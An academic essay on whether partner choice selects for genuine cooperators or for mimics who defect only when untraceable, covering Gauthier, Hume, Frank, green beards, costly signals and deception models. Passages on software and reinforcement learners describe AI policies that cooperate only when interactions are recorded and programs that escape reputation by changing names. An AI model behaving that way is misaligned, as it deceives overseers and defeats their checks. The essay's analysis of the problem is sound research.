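In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier asked how good detection has to be. He was replying to the Foole, a character in Hobbes's *Leviathan* who sees no reason to keep an agreement when he would gain more by breaking it. Gauthier calls such a person a straightforward maximiser. A constrained maximiser does her part of a fair, mutually beneficial plan if she expects the others to do theirs. If she expects them to defect, she looks after herself, as the Foole does.

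A constrained maximiser cooperates with a partner she trusts even in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once, so her cooperation with the right partners is genuine. She does not accept every offer that is better than nothing. Gauthier thought that others would take advantage of anyone known to accept all such offers, and he reserved the term "constrained maximiser" for people who cooperate on nearly fair terms.

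Straightforward maximisers do better than constrained maximisers when nobody knows anyone's disposition, because they can exploit whoever cooperates. If everyone's disposition is fully visible, constrained maximisers do better, because they cooperate with one another and refuse to cooperate with straightforward maximisers. Gauthier described real people as translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing, but not with certainty.

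Esmaeili (2021), in *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained*, sets out Gauthier's calculation for this case. Let the payoff be 1 for exploiting a partner, 0 for being exploited, *u*₂ for mutual cooperation and *u*₁ for mutual defection. (Gauthier writes *u″* and *u′* for the last two.) Let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. When two of them meet, *p* is the chance that they recognise each other and cooperate. When one of them meets a straightforward maximiser, *q* is the chance that she fails to recognise him while he recognises her, so that he exploits her. The expected payoffs are:

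Constrained maximiser: *u*₁ + *rp*(*u*₂ − *u*₁) − (1 − *r*)*qu*₁

Straightforward maximiser: *u*₁ + *rq*(1 − *u*₁)

Each agent starts from the payoff for mutual defection. The constrained agent gains when she finds another like her and loses when someone fools her, while the straightforward agent gains when he fools someone. Constraint pays if and only if

*p*/*q* > (1 − *u*₁)/(*u*₂ − *u*₁) + (1 − *r*)*u*₁/[*r*(*u*₂ − *u*₁)].

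The first term on the right compares the gain from exploiting a partner with the gain from cooperating. The second reflects what constrained agents lose to exploiters, and it grows as constrained agents become rarer.

With *u*₂ = 2/3, *u*₁ = 1/3 and *r* = 1/2, the terms are 2 and 1, so *p* must be more than three times *q*. To find how accurately people must judge their partners, suppose everyone reads any partner correctly with the same probability *a*, independently of how the partner reads them. Then *p* = *a*² and *q* = *a*(1 − *a*), so *p*/*q* = *a*/(1 − *a*). The table gives the results for the same payoffs and three values of *r*.

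| Share of constrained maximisers | *p*/*q* must exceed | Accuracy must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 92% |
| 50% | 3 | 75% |
| 90% | 2.1 | 68% |

If accuracy stays at 80%, constrained agents earn more than unconstrained ones once they make up more than a third of the population. If the type that earns more then becomes more common, constrained agents will take over when they start above one third and disappear when they start below it.

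Gauthier accepted that constraint would bring no benefit in a world of Fooles. In *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, Sugden points out that Gauthier showed only that constraint is beneficial when people are translucent enough and constrained maximisers are common enough, and that he offered informal speculation about whether actual people meet those conditions. Gauthier added that people can improve their ability to detect insincerity, and that neglecting this ability would be irrational.

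The lone mutant of Baumard and colleagues, a single constrained maximiser among Fooles, has nobody to cooperate with. That doesn't contradict this result, because Gauthier's straightforward maximisers defect whenever they meet in his one-shot game, whereas the self-interested agents in the two-step account cooperate to keep their partners. If partner choice has already made ordinary cooperation profitable, commitment doesn't have to be common to spread, though choosers must still be able to recognise it.

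Gauthier's agents meet at random, so his model does not include partner choice, and adding it would not necessarily help constrained maximisers. If he lost nothing by searching, a straightforward maximiser could keep looking until he found someone he could fool, collect a payoff of 1, and start again. He ends up worse off only if potential partners learn how he has behaved, or if he loses enough by searching while cooperative pairs stay together. The same condition applied with Out-for-Tat, where defectors did better until separation carried a penalty.

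Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, objects that Gauthier's argument applies only to a single actor entering a population of people who follow simple rules. If two rational actors each choose a disposition, taking account of the other's choice, both will choose constraint only under very demanding assumptions. This objection is serious for Gauthier's claim about what rationality requires, but weaker against an argument about selection, because types that spread by inheritance or imitation do follow rules and need not reason about which disposition to adopt.

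Translucency can also produce cooperation without commitment. Capraro and Halpern (2016) model players who believe that others may detect a decision to defect, for example by sensing their guilt. This belief can make cooperation worthwhile even for a purely self-interested player. A player who cooperates only for this reason is an instrumental cooperator, and would defect if convinced that nobody could detect the decision. Translucency selects for commitment only if partners can detect what a person would do in other situations as well as what that person is about to do now.

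### Which premises depend on being human

The algebra in Gauthier's condition holds for any agents with the payoffs he assumes, and Trivers's reason for distrusting an agent that cooperates out of calculation applies to software as well as to people. But several of the other premises are facts about human beings that may not be true of software.

Frank's first stage relies on a human form of impatience. A program that discounts future rewards at a constant rate per period does not reverse its choice just because a temptation is closer, so it does not need guilt to stick to its plans. His second stage relies on people's bodies revealing their feelings involuntarily. A program that produces text has no face, and it can express remorse whatever it will do next. Training may link its words to its later conduct, but an experimenter would have to show that the link exists in each system, and further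 training could remove it.

Software can have more or less information than people about whether it is being watched. Some programs have none, and the one-number learner from the first section could not have used it anyway. A program with access to the relevant records might be able to identify exactly which of its actions others can see. Its calculations may also take little computing power, and it can finish them without a delay that a partner could notice.

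Gossip harms a cheat only if people can connect the story with the right individual. People cannot easily change their faces or leave their histories behind, but a program may be able to return under a new name, so that after a mistake it would lose only the reputation attached to the old one. But if partners know that many copies of a program are running, they may hold one copy's defection against all of them, and the loss could then be much larger than any single person would face.

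## The case that partner choice selects for the appearance of commitment

Proponents of the opposing view agree that choosers want committed partners, but argue that an agent only has to seem committed to be rewarded. An agent that gives every sign of commitment but defects when nobody can trace the defection gains as much from being chosen as a committed agent does, and it also keeps what it makes by cheating.

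### The sensible knave

David Hume described such an agent in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751, reproduced by Hume Texts Online). His "sensible knave" agrees that honesty is the best policy as a general rule, but he follows it only when breaking it would harm him and takes advantage of all the exceptions.

Hume thought that self-interest might conflict with virtue only in the case of justice, by which he meant such things as respecting property and keeping promises. A man free to design his own character would choose benevolence, because it is pleasant to feel and wins other people's good will. To explain why justice is different, an appendix to the *Enquiry* compares benevolence to a wall, which gets higher with each stone, and justice to a vault, where each stone would fall without the others. The benefit of justice comes from people generally observing it, and a single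 just act may even do harm, as when the law takes a fortune from a generous man and returns it to a miser. The knave relies on everyone else to observe the rules of justice while he secretly breaks one.

Hume admitted that it would be difficult to satisfy anyone who thought this reasoning needed an answer. He replied that honest people are too averse to treachery for any profit to outweigh it, and that they enjoy peace of mind. Knaves who plan to cheat moderately and secretly, he added, often give in to temptation and then lose everyone's trust. He thought that even a knave who is never caught has given up the enjoyment of a good character for "worthless toys and gewgaws".

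Peace of mind may be a good reason to be honest, but it doesn't make honest people more common unless it also brings them partners or imitators. Hume's point about temptation does concern payoffs. A knave who gains 2 from each of 40 safe cheats is 80 better off than if he had stayed honest. If he then gives in to a temptation that loses him 100, he ends up 20 worse off, but if he has enough self-control to resist it, he keeps the 80. Like Frank's account of guilt as an aid to self-control, Hume's reply applies only to people who have trouble controlling themselves.

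Hume also discussed and rejected the view that all benevolence is hypocrisy and fidelity is "a snare to procure trust and confidence". The case for appearance can hold even if many people are sincere, as long as choosing partners by their signals gives sincere people no advantage over good imitators.

### Why not fake the emotion?

In Frank's account, sincere people can show their sincerity because guilt and sympathy affect the face and voice in ways that are hard to control. In 2003, the anthropologist Richard McElreath and colleagues asked why selection would not favour people who faked these emotions. Someone who could blush or weep at will, without any feeling that deterred them from cheating, would be trusted as much as a sincere person and could still cheat.

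Choosers do seem to respond to displays that are easy to produce. *Predictable and predictive emotions* cites many experiments in which strangers who interacted only once came to trust each other, especially when talk and emotion helped. Frank's answer is that most people can't produce the right expressions on demand. That may be true of people now, but it doesn't explain why selection left them unable to do it. A better explanation is that selection also acts on observers. As fakers become common, observers who ignore the old sign or look for a subtler one do better, so fakers may never gain a large advantage. If faking also carries its own disadvantage, fakers and genuine cooperators may both persist, as models in the next section show.

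A mimic can feel a real emotion that doesn't arise when nobody will find out. In their reply to commentators, Baumard and colleagues describe shame in roughly these terms. Guilt leads people to repair the damage and compensate the victim, while people who are ashamed of a wrong tend to hide it and avoid the victim. Baumard and colleagues conclude that shame serves to manage reputation. By their account, then, selection has produced at least one sincere emotion that protects a person's reputation. Someone with plenty of shame and little guilt would behave well whenever discovery seemed possible.

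In a commentary on the same article, Alex Shaw and Joshua Knobe suggested that fairness may have begun as a display. People rank their allies but don't want others to know the ranking, and anyone who openly favours a friend risks condemnation from third parties. Dividing things evenly signals impartiality. Shaw and Knobe found adults willing to waste a dollar for the sake of fairness, so they were not claiming that the concern is fake. But a display meant for third parties has no obvious use when no third parties are present.

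Baumard and colleagues argue that moral values have to be real because people are bad at faking them and others eventually find out. The economist Herbert Gintis replied in *Mutualism is only a part of human morality* (2013) that if faking morality had increased fitness, people would have evolved the ability to do it. On this view, being bad at faking morality can't explain why people are moral, because it needs an explanation itself.

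Gintis held that most people other than sociopaths have a genuine conscience. He explained it by their capacity to internalise norms, which means learning through upbringing to value what a norm requires for its own sake. This capacity first helped people look after themselves. Hygiene, patience and learning a skill bring benefits later, and a conscience makes them rewarding now, much as guilt counters impatience in Frank's account. Once people had this capacity, it could be "hijacked", in Gintis's word, to teach them to care about others.

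If Gintis is right, genuine cooperators exist, but partner choice need not be the reason. His account also faces a version of his own objection. A person who internalised only the norms that served her would do better than one who internalised them all, so Gintis needs to explain why people haven't evolved to be selective. One possible answer is that children can't tell in advance which norms will serve them. That is plausible for norms of patience and hard work, but less so for a norm against taking something when nobody is looking.

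Baumard and colleagues' comparison of humans with other animals offers an answer to the objection about faking. A species that cooperates only in hunting one kind of prey can choose partners by how they hunt and share that prey. Humans cooperate in an open-ended range of ventures, so they look for a general disposition to be fair, and they judge it from conduct, conversation and what others report. A human mimic therefore has far more to get right. Still, an agent that was fair whenever anyone might learn of its conduct would appear fair on all of this evidence, though it would have difficulty knowing when nobody would find out.

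In another commentary, Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues proposed a case that could distinguish between the two views. A person who has received an unfair benefit may be excluded if she discloses it, but if she hides it, others may later discover that she deceived them. Baumard and colleagues agreed that someone with a genuine sense of fairness should disclose the benefit, and said that experimental confirmation would be very valuable. The test would be most informative when discovery was very unlikely, because someone who only wants to appear fair would also disclose the benefit if he expected to be found out.

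### Selection on a signal

The argument about appearance can be made precise with an equation that George Price published in 1970. It gives the change in the average value of any trait from one generation to the next. Let *z* be an agent's disposition, with 1 for a genuine cooperator and 0 for anyone else, and let *w* be its success, measured by how many offspring or imitators it leaves. If these successors have the same disposition as the agent they came from, the average changes by

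Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*,

where *w̄* is average success. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is the average of *w* times *z*, minus the average of *w* times the average of *z*. It is positive when genuine cooperators tend to be more successful than others. (Price's full equation has a second term for differences between agents and their successors, which is zero here.)

Now suppose that success depends only on a signal *s*, which is 1 if the agent gives it and 0 if not. Success is then *a* + *bs* for some numbers *a* and *b*, and

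Δ*z̄* = *b* Cov(*s*, *z*) / *w̄*.

The average disposition therefore changes in proportion to the covariance between signal (*s*) and disposition (*z*). If half the agents are genuine cooperators and only they signal, the averages of *s*, *z* and *s* times *z* are all 0.5, so the covariance is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If half of the other agents signal too, the average of *s* rises to 0.75 and the covariance falls to 0.5 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.125. The last column of the table assumes that agents leave two successors if they signal and one if they don't.

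| Share of the others who signal | Cov(*s*, *z*) | Genuine cooperators after one generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 67% |
| Half | 0.125 | 57% |
| All | 0 | 50% |

Even in the middle row, selection does not favour genuine cooperators over mimics. The population starts with two genuine cooperators for every mimic, and every agent of either type leaves two successors, so the ratio stays at two to one. Genuine cooperators become more common only because the agents that don't signal are disappearing. Once those are gone, the genuine share of the population stays at two thirds.

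That assumes commitment does not lower a genuine cooperator's success. If passing up safe chances to cheat lowers it by *c*, a genuine cooperator's success is 2 − *c*. The average for everyone else is 1 + *q*, where *q* is the share of them who mimic the signal. Genuine cooperators increase only while 1 − *q* is greater than *c*. If *c* is 0.1, their share grows until mimics make up nine tenths of everyone else, then declines towards zero.

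Price's equation is true by definition, so the conclusion rests on the assumption that success depends on the signal alone. That assumption leaves out what happens after a chooser picks an agent. The chooser may discover that its partner is a mimic, leave, and tell others. Two genuine cooperators may also achieve more together than a mimic achieves with anyone. Success then depends on *z* as well as *s*, and genuine cooperators can increase even if every agent signals. But what happens after the choice can also favour the mimic. In the earlier example, Bob averaged 3.2 to Ann's 3 with the same partners because he defected when nobody could trace it. If his partners can't connect their losses with him, they have no reason to leave him in particular.

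### Policies that reward cannot tell apart

A similar limit applies to what a reinforcement learner can acquire. If two policies act alike in every situation that comes up in training, they produce the same sequences of events with the same probabilities. They therefore earn the same expected reward under any rule that bases reward on those events.

Suppose one policy always cooperates, and another cooperates unless it finds that nobody is recording the interaction. If training includes only recorded interactions, both policies earn the same reward, and training for longer on the same interactions would not change that. If training also includes unrecorded interactions in which defecting earns more, the second policy earns more reward than the first.

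Something other than reward could separate the policies, or they could stop acting alike during training. For example, if the second policy sometimes mistakes a recorded interaction for an unrecorded one, it loses partners, just as a person who cheats selectively does. Training will then push the learner to stop making an exception for unrecorded interactions or to get better at recognising them. If it recognises them well enough, the difference in reward disappears.

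When several rules fit the training equally well, a system's learning process may favor a simpler one. "Always cooperate" is simpler than "cooperate unless nobody is recording". But a learner that faces many kinds of situation needs to know what cooperating means in each, and "do whatever earns most" is also a simple rule. Which rule is simpler for a given system depends on how it represents the situations, so an experimenter would have to find out by testing.

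Learners also explore by sometimes trying actions their current policy would not choose, which can take them into situations the policy would never reach. Exploration helps genuine cooperation only if defecting is penalised in those situations, because a learner that enters an unrecorded interaction and finds that defecting brings more reward will learn to defect. An experimenter could set up interactions that look unrecorded and penalise defection in them. A learner trained this way might become a genuine cooperator, or it might only learn that interactions that look unrecorded are often recorded.

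### Green beards and secret handshakes

Biologists have studied a simple version of this problem in which agents recognise each other by a visible mark. In 1964 William Hamilton suggested that a gene might give its bearers a mark, make them recognise the mark in others, and make them help those who have it. Richard Dawkins later imagined the mark as a green beard, and such genes are now called green-beard genes. A green-beard gene can spread because its bearers direct their help to other bearers, but it is vulnerable to a mutation that produces the beard without the helping behaviour.

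Robson (1990), in *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, used a similar idea, the "secret handshake", to show how a population could escape from a bad equilibrium. He considered games with more than one evolutionarily stable strategy, a strategy that no rare alternative can displace once nearly everyone plays it. A population can be stuck with a stable strategy that has a lower payoff than another. Robson introduced a mutant that gives a costless signal and looks for the same signal in its opponent. It plays the better strategy against opponents that give the signal and the population's usual strategy against the rest, so it loses nothing when it doesn't see the signal.

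Suppose two hunters get 4 each if both hunt stag, a hunter who goes after hares gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone gets nothing. In a population of hare hunters, suppose a few mutants give a signal and hunt stag only with partners who give it too. They get 3 with ordinary partners and 4 with each other, so they spread. A mimic that gave the signal and then hunted hares would get only 3 with a mutant partner, so it would gain nothing in this game by copying the signal alone.

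In the Prisoner's Dilemma it does. Take the payoffs from the first section and let agents meet at random. Let *h* be the share of marked cooperators, who cooperate with anyone bearing the mark and defect against everyone else. Let *m* be the share of mimics, who bear the mark and always defect, and let *u* be the share of unmarked defectors. Their average payoffs are:

Marked cooperator: 3*h* + *u*

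Mimic: 5*h* + *m* + *u*

Unmarked defector: 1

Without mimics, marked cooperators do better than unmarked defectors however rare they are. At a tenth of the population they average 1.2 against 1, and as they take over, the average payoff rises towards 3. But a mimic among them gets close to 5. At any mixture of the three types, mimics earn 2*h* + *m* more than marked cooperators, so they spread at the cooperators' expense. Once there are more than two mimics for every marked cooperator, the cooperators do worse than even the unmarked defectors. The population ends up where it began, with everyone defecting and earning 1, until some new mark appears that no defector has yet copied. (Learners that choose partners by a visible trait can run into the same trouble, which comes up again with the experiments on reinforcement learners.)

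If others can trace a defection and the defector would lose a partner worth keeping, partner choice makes cooperation more like the stag hunt, where each agent does best to cooperate if the other does. If nobody can trace it, the payoffs are still those of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and a mark of cooperation is useful only until defectors copy it.

A mark can last longer if an agent can't display it without giving some of the help. The slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum* lives as single cells that gather when food runs out and form a stalk topped with spores. David Queller and colleagues reported in 2003 that one of its genes, *csA*, acts as a green beard. The gene makes a surface protein that sticks to the same protein on other cells. Cells that have it pull each other into the gathering group, and cells without it tend to get left behind. A cell can't display the protein without being sticky,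 so the mark and the help are the same thing. But sticking is the only help the protein guarantees. A cell could stick to the others and still avoid becoming part of the stalk, where the cells die.

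## The case that genuine cooperators and mimics persist together

Mimics do well when most other agents are cooperators and few agents check whether their partners are genuine. As mimics become more common, checking becomes worth the effort, and mimics find fewer agents to exploit. Frank therefore expected partner choice among people to sustain a mixture of genuine cooperators and mimics, in proportions that depend on how much effort it takes to tell them apart.

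### How much checking pays

In a small example of Frank's argument, two cooperators who work together get 4 each, and two mimics get 2 each. When a mimic works with a cooperator, the mimic defects and gets 6, and the cooperator gets nothing. The two types look alike, but a cooperator who gives up *s* of its payoff can tell them apart and pair with another cooperator.

Let *h* be the share of cooperators in the population. A cooperator who doesn't check expects 4*h*, and one who checks gets 4 − *s*. Checking is therefore worthwhile when *h* is below 1 − *s*/4, which is 75% when *s* is 1.

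When cooperators make up less than 75% of the population, they check their partners and get 3, while mimics can work only with each other and get 2, so the share of cooperators grows. Above 75%, cooperators stop checking. At 80%, for example, they get an average of 3.2, but mimics get 5.2, so the share of cooperators falls until they start checking again. The population therefore stays close to 75% cooperators.

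At that point the two types can do equally well only if cooperators check some of the time. Mimics get 2 when cooperators check and 5 when they don't. If cooperators check two thirds of the time, mimics average 3, the same as cooperators. The table gives the corresponding figures for other costs.

| Cost of checking | Share of cooperators | Average payoff of both types | How often cooperators check |
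|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 90% | 3.6 | 56% |
| 1 | 75% | 3 | 67% |
| 1.6 | 60% | 2.4 | 83% |

If checking lowers a cooperator's payoff by more than 2, cooperators who check get less than mimics get from each other, and cooperators who don't check always get 2 less than mimics, so cooperators disappear. The change is abrupt, because cooperators still make up half the population when checking lowers their payoff by just under 2.

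Living Economics' *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, a short summary of Frank's argument, predicts that a society has more defectors when character is harder to detect. In the example, a cooperator loses 4 by working with a mimic instead of another cooperator, so checking is worthwhile when the share of mimics times 4 is greater than *s*. If the victim of a mimic ended up with −4 instead of nothing, the loss would be 8, and with *s* at 1, mimics would make up only an eighth of the population.

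This share doesn't depend on how much a mimic gains by exploiting a cooperator. If that payoff rose from 6 to 8, mimics would still make up a quarter of the population, but cooperators would have to check 78% of the time to keep them at that level. This assumes that mimics can't become harder to detect. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* reports Frank's view that selection will favor more investment in scrutiny when cheats do more harm, and adds that it might also favor more investment in manipulation when cheating brings larger gains. Scrutiny and manipulation could then stay in balance, or one could outpace the other.

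The example also assumes that a cooperator who gives up *s* to check finds a good partner at once. Suppose instead that a cooperator loses *s* for each candidate it inspects. It then has to inspect an average of 1/*h* candidates, so checking yields 4 − *s*/*h*. If *s* is 0.4, the population can still settle at about 89% cooperators, but only if it starts above 20%. Below that, a cooperator loses more by searching than it gains by cooperating. If *s* is 1, checking is never better than taking a chance, and mimics take over from any starting point. So Frank's mixture can persist only if *s* is small, and cooperators may also need to be fairly common at the start.

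### Mimics that pay to avoid detection

*The cost and benefit of deception* (Physics Today, 2015) describes how the physicists Attila Szolnoki and Matjaž Perc added such mimics to a simulated Prisoner's Dilemma. The cooperators defected whenever they detected a defector. Some defectors gave up some of their payoff to always avoid detection, while the rest gave up nothing and risked being detected. Up to 36 million players on a square grid played against their four neighbours and could switch strategies depending on how well they had done.

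In one run, cooperators first spread at the expense of plain defectors and then lost share to deceptive ones. In other runs, deception sometimes became more effective when its cost rose, and better detection did not always promote cooperation.

A likely reason is that each type does well against one of the others and badly against another. Deceivers exploit cooperators, cooperators can withstand plain defectors, and plain defectors do better than deceivers because hiding defection reduces a deceiver's payoff. A larger reduction can end up helping deceivers, because it favours plain defectors, which then lets cooperators spread and gives deceivers more of them to exploit. The players in the simulation could not leave their neighbours, however, so it shows how such deception affects conditional cooperation only without partner choice.

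### When a costly signal stays honest

Choosers need not do all the checking themselves. They can favour candidates who have given a costly signal of commitment, such as an expensive gift or a long apprenticeship. The cognitive scientist Tadeg Quillien notes that a verbal assurance may not convince anyone when partners' interests differ. A costly signal is reliable only if its net benefit is higher for committed senders than for uncommitted ones.

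Suppose a partnership lasts four rounds and a cooperating agent gets 3 points in each, for a total of 12. A mimic defects in the first round, gets 5 points, and loses its partner. Agents that don't send the signal find no partner and get nothing. If sending the signal subtracts more than 5 points but less than 12, only the genuine cooperator gains by sending it, and choosers can trust everyone who does.

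Now suppose the mimic cooperates for three rounds and defects in the last, when it has no partnership left to lose. It earns 3 + 3 + 3 + 5 = 14. Any signal cost high enough to deter this mimic will also deter a genuine agent. If the cost is below 12, both will send the signal. Between 12 and 14 only the mimic will, and above 14 neither will.

The signal works better if nobody knows which round will be the last. Suppose each round has a 3/4 chance of being followed by another. A partnership still lasts four rounds on average, so a genuine agent still expects a payoff of 12. A mimic that plans to defect in the fifth round expects about 9.8, and one that plans to defect in the tenth expects about 11.5. A signal that lowers the sender's payoff by 11 keeps out the first mimic but not the second. The second does little harm, because only about 8% of partnerships reach a tenth round.

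An uncertain ending doesn't help if the mimic can defect without being found out. In the four-round partnership, one untraceable defection brings the mimic a total of 14 whichever round it happens in, and a second raises the total to 16. The signal fails against both the waiting mimic and the agent that cheats only in secret because neither loses its partner by defecting.

Freedom to change partners creates another problem. If an agent has to produce the signal only once and can then show it to any number of partners, the impatient mimic can take 5 from one partner, leave, and repeat this with others, collecting 15 from three partners. To prevent this, either each new partner must require a fresh signal, or partners must learn of a defection before the mimic reaches them.

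Even when the signal keeps mimics like these out, it doesn't separate genuine cooperators from instrumental ones, who also expect 12 and will give up as much to send it. The signal is useful evidence that the sender expects to stay, but Ann and Bob would both send it.

A well-known model of costly signals has a similar limit. In 2001 Gintis, Eric Alden Smith and Samuel Bowles proposed that people provide benefits to their group as an honest sign of their quality as an ally or mate. A good hunter can provide meat more easily than a poor one, so generosity with meat is evidence of skill. In the model, generosity can spread without repeated dealings because the signal wins alliances. But a skilled hunter can still cheat an ally, so evidence of quality isn't evidence of commitment. To reveal commitment, the signal would have to be harder for uncommitted agents to send, or benefit them less, and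 the waiting mimic shows how hard that is to arrange.

### Coexistence without reading anyone

Genuine cooperators can also persist when nobody can tell them from mimics, if being trustworthy makes people more willing to trust. Adriani and Sonderegger (2013), in *Trust, Trustworthiness and the Consensus Effect*, start from the finding that people tend to expect others to be like themselves. This can be rational, because a person who doesn't know how many people are trustworthy can treat herself as a sample of one.

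In their model, a buyer decides whether to deal with a seller she knows nothing about. Opportunists cheat whenever someone trusts them, and trustworthy people never cheat. Each deal happens once, with no reputation at stake, so the trustworthy are genuine cooperators. If the evidence suggests that a share *m* of the population is trustworthy, and the variance *v* measures the uncertainty of this estimate, a trustworthy buyer puts the chance of a trustworthy seller at *m* + *v*/*m*, and an opportunist puts it at *m* − *v*/(1 − *m*).

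For example, suppose a buyer keeps 7 if she stays out, gets 10 from an honest seller, and gets nothing from a cheat. She should buy if she thinks the seller is at least 70% likely to be honest. Suppose also that 75% of people are trustworthy and that the evidence gives this estimate with a variance of 0.03. Trustworthy buyers then put the chance of honesty at 79% and buy, while opportunists put it at 63% and stay out. Buying is the right decision here because it earns the trustworthy an average of 7.5, compared with the 7 that opportunists keep.

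Opportunists have the advantage as sellers. If cheating brings an extra 0.5, and only the trustworthy three quarters of buyers are willing to deal, an opportunist gains an average of 0.375 by cheating. But it loses 0.5 by staying out as a buyer, so the trustworthy do better overall when everyone is equally likely to be buyer or seller.

Honest types usually can't take over, though. If their share rises to 85% and the variance falls to 0.02, opportunists put the chance of honesty at about 72% and start to buy as well. This removes the opportunists' only disadvantage, and they still gain by cheating. Somewhere between these points the two types can do equally well, and Adriani and Sonderegger give conditions under which such a mixture is stable. A population made up only of opportunists is also stable, so the result again depends on where the population starts.

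The mixture can survive as long as buyers' information about the population is imperfect, but the range of conditions that allow it narrows as that information improves. Better protection against cheating can even reduce the number of trustworthy people in the long run. If it makes opportunists willing to deal, the trustworthy lose the advantage of being less suspicious.

These cooperators survive because they take up good opportunities that suspicious people refuse, not because someone can recognise them, as in Frank's account. Choosers reward neither commitment nor its signals, so partner choice in the usual sense doesn't explain the result. Finding sincere people and cheats living side by side would therefore not be enough to confirm Frank's account.

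### When the ability to deceive evolves

In Frank's example, the effort of checking is fixed, but the ability to conceal preferences can evolve along with the preferences. In 2011 the economists Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson criticised models that leave this out, writing that "we cannot simply assume that mimicry is impossible".

Heller and Mohlin (2019) model the evolution of both preferences and deception in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*. Each agent has preferences, which can be of any kind, and a level of cognitive sophistication, numbered from one upwards. The agent acts on its preferences, but its material payoff determines how fast its type spreads. Economists call this the indirect evolutionary approach.

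Level one sophistication carries no penalty, and each higher level carries a larger penalty than the one below, because brains need energy or because time spent learning to deceive is lost to other skills. Agents meet at random and play once. When two agents of different levels meet, the more sophisticated one has some chance of deceiving the other. If it succeeds, it sees its partner's preferences and can make the partner believe anything about what it will do. If it fails, or if the two are at the same level, each sees the other's preferences perfectly, and they play an equilibrium in which each does the best it can by its own preferences, given what the other does.

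A population is stable in this model if no small group of newcomers can do better than the agents already there. Heller and Mohlin found that every stable population is efficient, except in special games with ties among the payoffs. In an efficient population, each pair of agents gets the largest possible total payoff, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section is the 6 that two cooperators share.

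The proof uses Robson's secret handshake argument. If the most sophisticated agents defected against each other, a few newcomers at the same level could cooperate among themselves and spread. This holds even when deception takes little effort, because agents at the same level can't deceive each other.

A mixture of types that cooperate only with their own kind cannot last, because each type would do better as it became more common and met its own kind more often. A small accidental increase in one type's share would therefore keep growing. In a stable population, then, everyone cooperates with everyone, and sophistication above level one is only a disadvantage, so all the agents end up at level one.

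Such agents are easy to deceive, so whether their cooperation lasts depends on whether deceiving them brings a net gain. An agent that defects against a cooperator gets 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. Heller and Mohlin divide the cost of each higher level by the probability that an agent at that level deceives one at level one. The lowest of these ratios is the effective cost of deception. Cooperation is stable if and only if the gain from defecting is no greater than this cost.

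For instance, suppose level two reduces an agent's payoff by 0.5 and lets it deceive a level-one agent 20% of the time, while level three reduces its payoff by 1.2 and lets it succeed half the time. The ratios of lost payoff to success rate are 2.5 and 2.4, both above 2, so deceivers can't invade. If level three succeeded 75% of the time, its ratio would fall to 1.6. A deceiver would then gain an average of 0.75 × 2 = 1.5, more than the 1.2 it loses, and cooperation would no longer be stable.

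The cooperators in the stable population are genuine by the definition used here. They meet each partner once, and they cooperate because they prefer to, as long as the partner will too. If they see that a partner would defect, they defect as well, much as Gauthier's constrained maximisers do. The stable population contains no mimics. Frank's model leads to a mixture of cooperators and mimics and Heller and Mohlin's doesn't, mainly because Frank's cooperators must give up some of their payoff to read a partner, so they stop reading when mimics are rare. In Heller and Mohlin's model, agents can read one another without losing any payoff unless someone gives up payoff to prevent it, so cooperators keep reading their partners even when there are no mimics.

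In this model, the Prisoner's Dilemma has no stable population if deception takes too few resources. Heller and Mohlin conjecture that the population would instead cycle endlessly. Nearly everyone would be naive and cooperative for a time, then agents of different levels would appear and cooperation would decline. Genuine cooperators and deceivers might both persist this way, but only with each becoming common in turn.

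Stable mixtures do appear in some other games. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, where one player's gain is the other's loss, agents of different levels can coexist because more sophisticated agents win more often but their sophistication subtracts more from their payoffs. This competition can leave everyone much worse off. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. Level-two agents always deceive level-one agents, but being at level two lowers an agent's payoff by 1, and being at level three lowers it by more than 2. If a tenth of the agents are at level one and the rest are at level two, everyone averages −0.9, whereas everyone would average zero if nobody were sophisticated. Heller and Mohlin find another mixture in the Hawk-Dove game, a model of fights over a resource, when agents can have preferences that depend on their opponent's type. Each type cooperates only with itself, and higher types exploit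 lower ones.

The result for the Prisoner's Dilemma depends heavily on agents reading their partners' types perfectly. Heller and Mohlin also examined a version in which an agent that isn't deceived sees its partner's type only with some probability, and otherwise learns nothing. If that probability is below one, cooperation in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma can't be stable, however much effort deception takes. This is much less favorable to cooperation than Gauthier's conclusion that imperfect detection can be good enough. Gauthier compared only two dispositions, while Heller and Mohlin let newcomers have any preferences, so a cooperative population must withstand many more kinds of invader.

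The assumptions about deception, by contrast, favor deceivers. A deceived agent believes whatever the deceiver wants, and never learns from similar stories it has heard before. Heller and Mohlin defend this on the grounds that each deceiver tells a different story, so nobody hears enough examples of any one kind. They expect the cooperative populations to remain stable if deception is weaker.

The model also has no partner choice, since agents meet at random. A cooperator that recognises a bad partner can only defect in return, and would do better if it could leave. But partner choice wouldn't help it against a deceiver it failed to recognise, because leaving requires the same knowledge as defecting.

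### When complicated strategies cost more

An agent with cooperative preferences has to work out what those preferences recommend against each partner. Doing the same thing every time might take less computation. In *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk study whether altruism or spite can survive against agents that take this shortcut. They call a preference "other-regarding" if it gives weight, positive or negative, to how well someone else does.

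They use a game in which each player chooses how much effort to make. With one of the game's constants set to 1, a player who makes effort *a* and whose partner makes effort *b* gets a payoff of *a*(*κb* + 1 − *a*). Each player's effort raises the other's payoff when *κ* is positive and lowers it when *κ* is negative. A player wants to maximise its own payoff plus *α* times its partner's, so *α* is positive for an altruist, negative for a spiteful player and zero for an egoist.

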